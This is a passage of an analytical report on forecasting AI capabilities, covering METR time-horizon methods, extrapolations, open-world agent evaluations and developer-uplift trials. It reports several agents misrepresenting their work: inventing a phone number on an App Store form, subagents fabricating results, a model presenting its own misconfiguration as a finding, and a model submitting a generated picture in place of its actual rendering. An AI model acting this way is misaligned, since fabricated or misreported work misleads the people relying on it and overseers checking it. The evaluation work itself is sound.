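The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch warned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much. Several accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not tell from its data whether the pace had changed once or keeps rising. A forecaster who assumes a single change will get much later dates than one who assumes that the pace keeps rising.

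### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score of 150 means little to people outside the field. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) proposed a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the same task as the AI. Their procedure has five steps.

1. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
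2. Each AI model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon works the same way.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

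The curve in the third step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Solving for a probability of 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which give the following success rates.

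| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

The last row is extrapolated from a fitted curve, because METR's suite has no task longer than about 30 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

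METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of one and a half to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single, coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

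### The trend and its weak end

The original study used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the others.

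| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a very weak test of the revision because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the later rows, some of the speed-up comes from the change in tasks. Version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models didn't change. But most of the difference between seven months and 89 days comes from looking at a later period, and that faster trend appears with both sets of tasks.

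By spring 2026 the time horizons of the best models were approaching the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

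Scores on a saturated multiple-choice test bunch near the maximum, whereas METR's method produces a very wide range when a model solves most of the longest tasks, because the tasks can no longer show the model's upper limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours.

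In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its figures depend on modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake that made every fitted curve too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For the note, it tried other reasonable changes on Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the correction | 12 hours |
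| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 7.6 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | about 7.2 hours |

The second row gives the model a better record but a shorter 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve fits Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently along its whole length, which stretches it at the far end, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Without the easy failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

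The third row reflects uncertainty about how long the tasks take. METR calculated that 80% of its time estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks that look extremely long will have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR was least sure about its correction for this. It also tried several other curves, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. None of the changes moved the estimate outside the published interval, and METR still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

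The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is partly because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the slope unchanged. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks don't cancel. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would distort the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. The reanalysis also found that ignoring failed human attempts, as METR does, biases the results against the models. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

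Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming an experienced programmer was available for a month. In September 2026 METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on only five difficult tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's end-of-year update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed clearly useful.

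METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The trial task was to speed up the training of a small language model, whose training time volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. Given up to $10,000 per run, the best two of six AI models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. One task can't represent AI research, but the measure doesn't saturate as a pass-or-fail test does, and it includes the cost of failed ideas, which took up most of the human contributors' time.

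### Extrapolating to a month

A working year of 2,000 hours contains about 167 hours a month. To estimate when the 50% horizon will reach that length, a forecaster counts the doublings still needed and multiplies by the doubling time:

months to wait = log₂(167 ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in months

A time horizon of 16 hours must double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). That would take about 24 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months, or about 15 months at version 1.1's doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Claude Mythos Preview's interval.

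| Current horizon | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months | 18 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 15 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR published the estimate, the middle row gives May 2028 at the slower rate and August 2027 at the faster one. The dates in the table range from December 2026 to November 2028. Uncertainty about the starting point affects the date slightly more than the choice between the two rates. The 89-day doubling time would bring the middle estimate forward to about March 2027. The original study's trend reached month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

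Requiring higher reliability makes the projected date later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there takes 5.4 doublings, which would take 23 months at the faster rate.

There are reasons to expect either rate to change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that the recent pace depends on companies rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 when this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. But METR's November study of Anthropic, reported in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), suggests that AI may now be speeding up AI research, which could make growth faster.

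The figures available so far don't settle which rate is right. By November 2026, six months after the estimate of 16 hours, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about 29 hours, and a 4.3-month doubling time would have produced one of about 42 hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours, which lies between the two predictions. Because he inferred this from other benchmarks, his estimate couldn't have shown whether performance on long tasks had stopped tracking performance on those benchmarks.

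### A month-long task and a month of work

A model with a 167-hour time horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in a suite like METR's. The human completion times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that experts in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster, so some of these month-long tasks might take an expert only a few days.

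The tasks are also unusually tidy. Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, starts from METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves dealing with other agents, and few punish a mistake heavily or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

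METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, so the trend isn't peculiar to one set of programming puzzles. But METR expects the horizons themselves to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Horizons for some work will be longer than METR's figure, and Redwood Research's estimate for large, easily checked software projects was far above it. But a manager's month consists largely of conversations, changing priorities and decisions whose results appear much later, and programming horizons don't measure those. Open-world evaluations, which give agents messy real tasks, come closer to measuring such work.

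Records from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison with real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long each task would take a human. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

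| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and three of the four implied horizons lie outside the range of the data. Still, the October figure for 80% success agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. Predictions from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The essay argues that the gap is widening.

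The table suggests that growth in the time horizon depends on the success rate used. At a 50% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, but it started from a much lower level. At 80%, the horizon barely changed. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed some short ones.

If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, a forecaster could correct for it by adding about 22 months (five doublings at the faster rate) to any date based on METR's 80% horizon. If the gap widened, that correction would be too small. The 50% trend is the better guide for work where a program can reject bad attempts and the agent can retry. The almost flat 80% trend is more relevant to work that a company wants to hand over without checking, and it does not support a date as early as 2027.

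## Long tasks in real settings

Benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, which rules out a lot of ordinary work. No program can reliably tell whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a client would pay for an animation. Some evaluators have therefore started giving agents one long task at a time in the outside world and reading closely what the agents did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation and describe it by five features:

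- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- There is only one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Evaluators judge the run mainly from the agent's logs, the record of what it did, and not from an average score.

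A project can lack one of these and still count as an open-world evaluation. Such an evaluation looks a lot like a showcase, since both tend to present a single impressive run. The difference is that evaluators set the task and the standard for success first, count every intervention, and read the logs for things that went wrong. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser was real work in a real setting, but its purpose was to fix the browser. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project as an evaluation only if somebody had systematically and publicly documented the agent's role.

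By that standard, reporting in the field is still uneven. Almost every published example that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside capability.

### Getting an app into the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run these evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the publishing process, which requires a developer to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers.

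The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Setting it up took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees, mostly to configure a virtual Mac, the logging and the agent's accounts. Two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, exposed bugs in the scaffold. The team told the agent that this was an evaluation, that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and that it could freely ask a human to handle obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

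In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, but after a reminder it found a stored access key and carried on without signing in.

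Kapoor and colleagues call this a memory-management issue rather than a gap in capability, since the agent could log in. A forecaster has less reason to excuse the failure, because a long job requires keeping track of things over many days.

The logs also showed a problem that was not visible in the final result. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, when it should have asked the team. Apple approved the app anyway. The rule against avoidable requests may have encouraged the agent to invent the number. If it had asked, the team might have counted a second avoidable intervention, so the published count of one makes the agent look slightly more independent than it was.

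The total cost was about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided, about 2,900 checks over ten days at roughly 34 cents each. Partway through, without prompting, the agent passed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who wanted to flood the store with apps would pay much closer to $25 for each one, plus the one-time setup cost. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

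The published app is good evidence that an agent can get through a slow, bureaucratic process that wasn't designed for it. But the app was not good. Its sound switch did nothing, and its store screenshot had visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds at this task nine times in ten is only 1.8 times as likely to produce it as one that succeeds half the time.

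### A compiler, a browser and a web framework

Three software projects from early 2026 were far more ambitious. The table, based on the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, separates what the agents produced from what people supplied.

| Project | What the agents produced | What people supplied | What outsiders reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic); two weeks, about $20,000 | A compiler that could build the Linux kernel | A substantial scaffold, monitoring and existing test suites | It failed to compile "hello world" as installed |
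| Web browser (Wilson Lin, Cursor); one week, an estimated $10,000 to $50,000 | Over a million lines of code that could display simple websites | The setup and coordination of hundreds of agents | One attempt to build it ended in 32 errors |
| Next.js replacement (Steve Faulkner, Cloudflare); about a week, $1,100 | A reported 94% of Next.js's programming interface | Close collaboration, existing tests and an existing build tool | Security weaknesses |

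A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's agents, all running Claude, wrote one that passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, the standard free compiler. It could also build a major database, video software and the game Doom. But the programs it built ran less efficiently than those GCC builds with optimisation switched off. Once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines, the agents' fixes started to break existing features.

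Kapoor and colleagues recount that reactions were polarised. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw a compiler that no competent specialist would release. Both were right, because the result was impressive as sustained work on a well-defined task but weak as software people could use. Carlini had not specified clearly which of the two the project was meant to test.

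The existing tests matter a lot for forecasting. C is precisely defined, and people had spent decades writing programs to test whether compilers handle it correctly. A company that wants an agent to build a new product rarely has such tests, and writing them can be a large part of the job.

In the browser project, people contributed mainly by organising the work. Lin ran hundreds of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the agents all had equal status, only two or three worked effectively, and the project recovered after they were reorganised into a hierarchy. A headline about a million lines of code omits this and presents length as an achievement, although a program can be long because it is badly written. On the project's public issue page, users complained that the welcome page hung when they built the browser with the standard script.

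Cloudflare's project cost by far the least, and its agents had the most help. Faulkner worked with Claude to recreate Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, on top of Vite, an existing build tool that already provided much of the functionality. The makers of Next.js had also written extensive tests. The $1,100 therefore covered only the last part of a job that other people had largely specified, and it would be a poor estimate of the cost of building a new framework.

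None of these projects included a count of failures, but a later benchmark, Epoch AI's MirrorCode, does. It tests agents on reimplementing large existing programs. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led in June with a 56% solve rate, and a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention. Agents thus succeed fairly often at rebuilding software, so the early projects were probably not flukes. However, every MirrorCode task starts from a finished program that somebody else designed.

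Software tests also don't usually include people trying to trick the agent, as customers may. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop. The first version lost money because it planned poorly, invented facts and gave excessive discounts. A second version, with newer models, reported a profit each week, but staff at the Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving its stock away. The agent had become better at ordinary shopkeeping within months but remained seriously vulnerable to manipulation.

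### Answering a research question

An agent doing research has no finished program to copy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

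This is the July preprint whose two rejections were discussed earlier as a test of whether mathematical ability carries over. Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without knowing the right answers, when changes in the incoming data have made a model for tables of data less accurate.

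The original authors wrote the questions and tried not to hint at promising approaches. But in the brief for the alarm, they listed four features of such models and warned that a detector that ignored them would miss useful information. The agent therefore had some guidance on where to look, which makes its failure on this question slightly more informative.

Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days per question, $3,000 in model fees, time on rented graphics processors and full web access. People granted a one-day extension (included in the six days), patched a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable final draft.

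The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better.

Both original authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong when experiments failed. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, based largely on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, lead author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a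 huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

That agent also proposed a simpler alarm that did not use the model's internals. It beat two existing methods on artificial data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.60 on real data.

Neither agent ran out of resources. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had returned another rejection. Both final papers also ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them for exceeding the nine-page limit, which was in the agents' instructions.

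Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use it to train agents to do better research, and progress could be quick. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same results. Testing the reviewer on a mixture of strong and weak human papers would show whether it can tell them apart.

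How far the result should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median chance they gave of a "weak accept" or better was 30%, so they thought rejection was more likely, and the rejections should have changed their forecasts little. The engineering was more surprising, because nine of the eleven who answered that question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

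### How far to trust the rejections

Two papers are a very small sample, and both concerned experimental machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They were also coauthors of the study, and the study's core team included someone who had cowritten the original alarm paper. None of this is likely to have made a good paper look bad, because the scores were far below acceptance and the complaints were specific enough for other specialists to check. The team has released the agent's work on the question whose original paper is now public.

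The core team was open about its views, and some members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. Such a team might set a harder test or notice failures more readily in the logs. Not all the coauthors shared those views, and they disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had committed to an early conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, members of the team say they would like critics with opposing views to join the core team for future tests.

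The scaffold is harder to rule out as an explanation. A bug forced OpenClaw to reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory. One reader of the essay argued that how well an agent budgets time, decides when to stop exploring and judges when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model.

Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by repeating the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It found real data, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. Budget handling therefore seems to vary with the setup, while the experiments were weak in both. With only two scaffolds tested, a better one might still help.

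The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors took months, and nobody gave another research team the same question and six days. A competent team might have failed too. Acceptance at NeurIPS is uncertain even for finished human papers. When the conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Publication at such a conference is a demanding standard for an agent, and agents could reach a milestone such as "speeds up most research projects" well before they meet that standard.

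The study also did not cover the strongest models. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not usefully test it, and newer models have appeared since. The rejections are reasonable evidence that agents in mid-2026 couldn't run a research project on their own, but they give almost no indication of how long that will remain true.

### Office work and freelance projects

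Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave agents three of Ho's own work tasks in February 2026. The agents had to recreate an interactive web page, write an article and move an article onto two websites. They failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. They kept making formatting mistakes and inventing facts. Ho's results also suggested that agents could handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer when working with text than when they had to look at a screen and click.

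Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standard they would apply to an employee, broken down into a list of requirements. A model that met all of them could take over the task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

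Some of the mistakes resemble those in the shadow evaluations. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A person who knew little about AI might have believed it.

On 17 November Epoch published a new round, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

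A model can meet 65% of requirements on average, as in October, and still complete no tasks, because it has to meet every requirement to complete one. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each independently 65% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about once in 5,500 attempts (0.65^20). At 97%, it would do so 54% of the time. The number of completed tasks could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, but a quick rise isn't guaranteed, because the requirements that models still miss are probably the hard ones. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation for this reason.

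Epoch also removes tasks from the test once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, the test will tend to show no successes however much work AI takes over, so forecasters should count the removed tasks too.

The Remote Labor Index covers more work and a wider range of fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale Labs puts the median project at 11.5 hours of work and $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

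When the index was released in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest published score, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% range of about 12% to 21% from chance alone. Its score predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

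Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better elicitation rather than better models. The newer models ran on a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of improvement in the models, since both had this setup.

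Human grading was essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but its scores for newer ones were far too high, at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model in design software, which AI judges do badly. The judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help to track progress but not to measure how much work AI can do.

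The index's results also limit what forecasters can infer from METR's time horizons. Time horizons rest on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on work that takes people longer, but on the index's projects the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish some digital art or coding that takes a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a specialist can do quickly. For freelance work in general, forecasters can therefore learn little from a doubling of the horizon about which jobs AI can now do.

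In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because these projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Before the AI starts, someone has already agreed with the client on what to make and gathered the files.

### Reporting a small number of runs

Close reading of the logs makes these tests worth their cost. A score of zero for the two research papers would not have shown whether the agents couldn't write the code or couldn't choose the experiments, and a forecaster would treat those failures very differently. But logs from a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will miss things and may most easily find the failures they expect. In the shadow evaluations, researchers spent over a hundred hours on the logs and still couldn't agree on what caused some failures.

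Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat. Websites change, and people post solutions and accounts of earlier attempts online, so next year's agent will face an easier version of this year's task. With one or two runs per agent, luck can affect the results more than the difference between two models does. These evaluations are therefore poorly suited to measuring the rate of progress, which is also needed to forecast timelines. The Remote Labor Index is better for this because it has 240 fixed projects, but it provides less detail about each attempt.

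A record of interventions also leaves out the help people give before the run starts. Dry runs remove faults unrelated to the agent's ability, but they also let people learn where it struggles and change the instructions. Before the shadow evaluations, the team saw the pilot agents commit too early and added directions to explore for longer. The directions didn't work, but if they had, the final log would have shown an agent exploring patiently with no intervention during the run.

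Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for running and reporting such tests. The cases in the second column show why each is useful.

| Recommendation | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| State what ability the test measures and what a success would imply | Readers judged the C compiler by different standards |
| Record when, why and how people step in | Treating the OpenClaw crash as no fault of the agent was a judgment call |
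| Analyse the logs and publish them | The invented phone number was visible only there |
| Monitor the agent during the run | Agents in another project, AI Village, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails |
| Do dry runs first | They exposed bugs in the App Store scaffold |
| Report costs along with results | Nearly all of the App Store budget went on waiting |

Following the list would make individual runs much easier to interpret, but it would do less to prevent selective reporting of runs. None of its six items calls for evaluators to announce a task in advance or publish failed attempts.

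Repeating the runs would also help, and it need not always be expensive. The App Store agent built and submitted its app for $25, so the $1,000 spent on one run could have paid for about 40 builds. These could have stopped before submission, as the dry runs did, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Forty attempts would be enough to estimate the success rate on that part of the task to within about 15 percentage points.

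## Measurements of AI's effect on research and coding

Evaluators of long tasks try to minimize human help and record any that remains. In ordinary work, most people want to work with AI, as when a programmer uses an AI tool throughout the day. Researchers express how much the tool adds as uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. With an uplift of 2, people do in one hour what would otherwise take them two.

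Uplift matters to a forecast for two reasons. It indicates how much of a job AI can take over in ordinary use, whereas a showcase presents selected examples. And when AI helps the people who build AI, high uplift could bring the next model sooner, which would change how quickly AI reaches the capability being forecast.

### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article about the trial, explains the design. Each programmer listed tasks they needed to do anyway, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

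The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The size of the slowdown is fairly uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and at the lower end AI made almost no difference. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers estimated, so the trial gives much stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down by any particular amount.

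It isn't clear why the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Nate Rush, one of the METR researchers, told IBM that the study couldn't establish the reason. Quentin Anthony, who took part, compared using AI to pressing a button that has a 1% chance of fixing everything, and said this was more fun than doing the work. He also blamed the distraction of social media.

These programmers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from a tool without that knowledge, and they used tools from early 2025. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said the Claude 4 models were already far better. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgment of their speed still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed. They believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but the measured figure was 0.84 times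 (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

### Why the second trial came out too low

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, equivalent to speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include no effect.

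METR doesn't trust these numbers because the trial required people to do some tasks without AI, and a growing number of programmers refused to take part on those terms (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Others took part but, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), withheld work they expected AI to speed up.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if the programmers who benefit most from AI refuse to join. Suppose AI halves the working time of 50 programmers and does nothing for another 50, so the average saving is 25%. If 40 of the first 50 refuse, the trial will consist of ten people who save half their time and 50 who save none. Their average saving is about 8%, a third of the true figure.

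This bias probably grows as the tools improve, because more people then refuse to work without them. A series of such trials could show a flat uplift while the real uplift was rising. The refusals are only weak evidence that AI helps, since the programmers in the first trial would presumably also have said that they worked faster with AI.

Two other changes made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some programmers had also started to run several AI agents at once. If a programmer supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, timing each task separately counts that hour three times.

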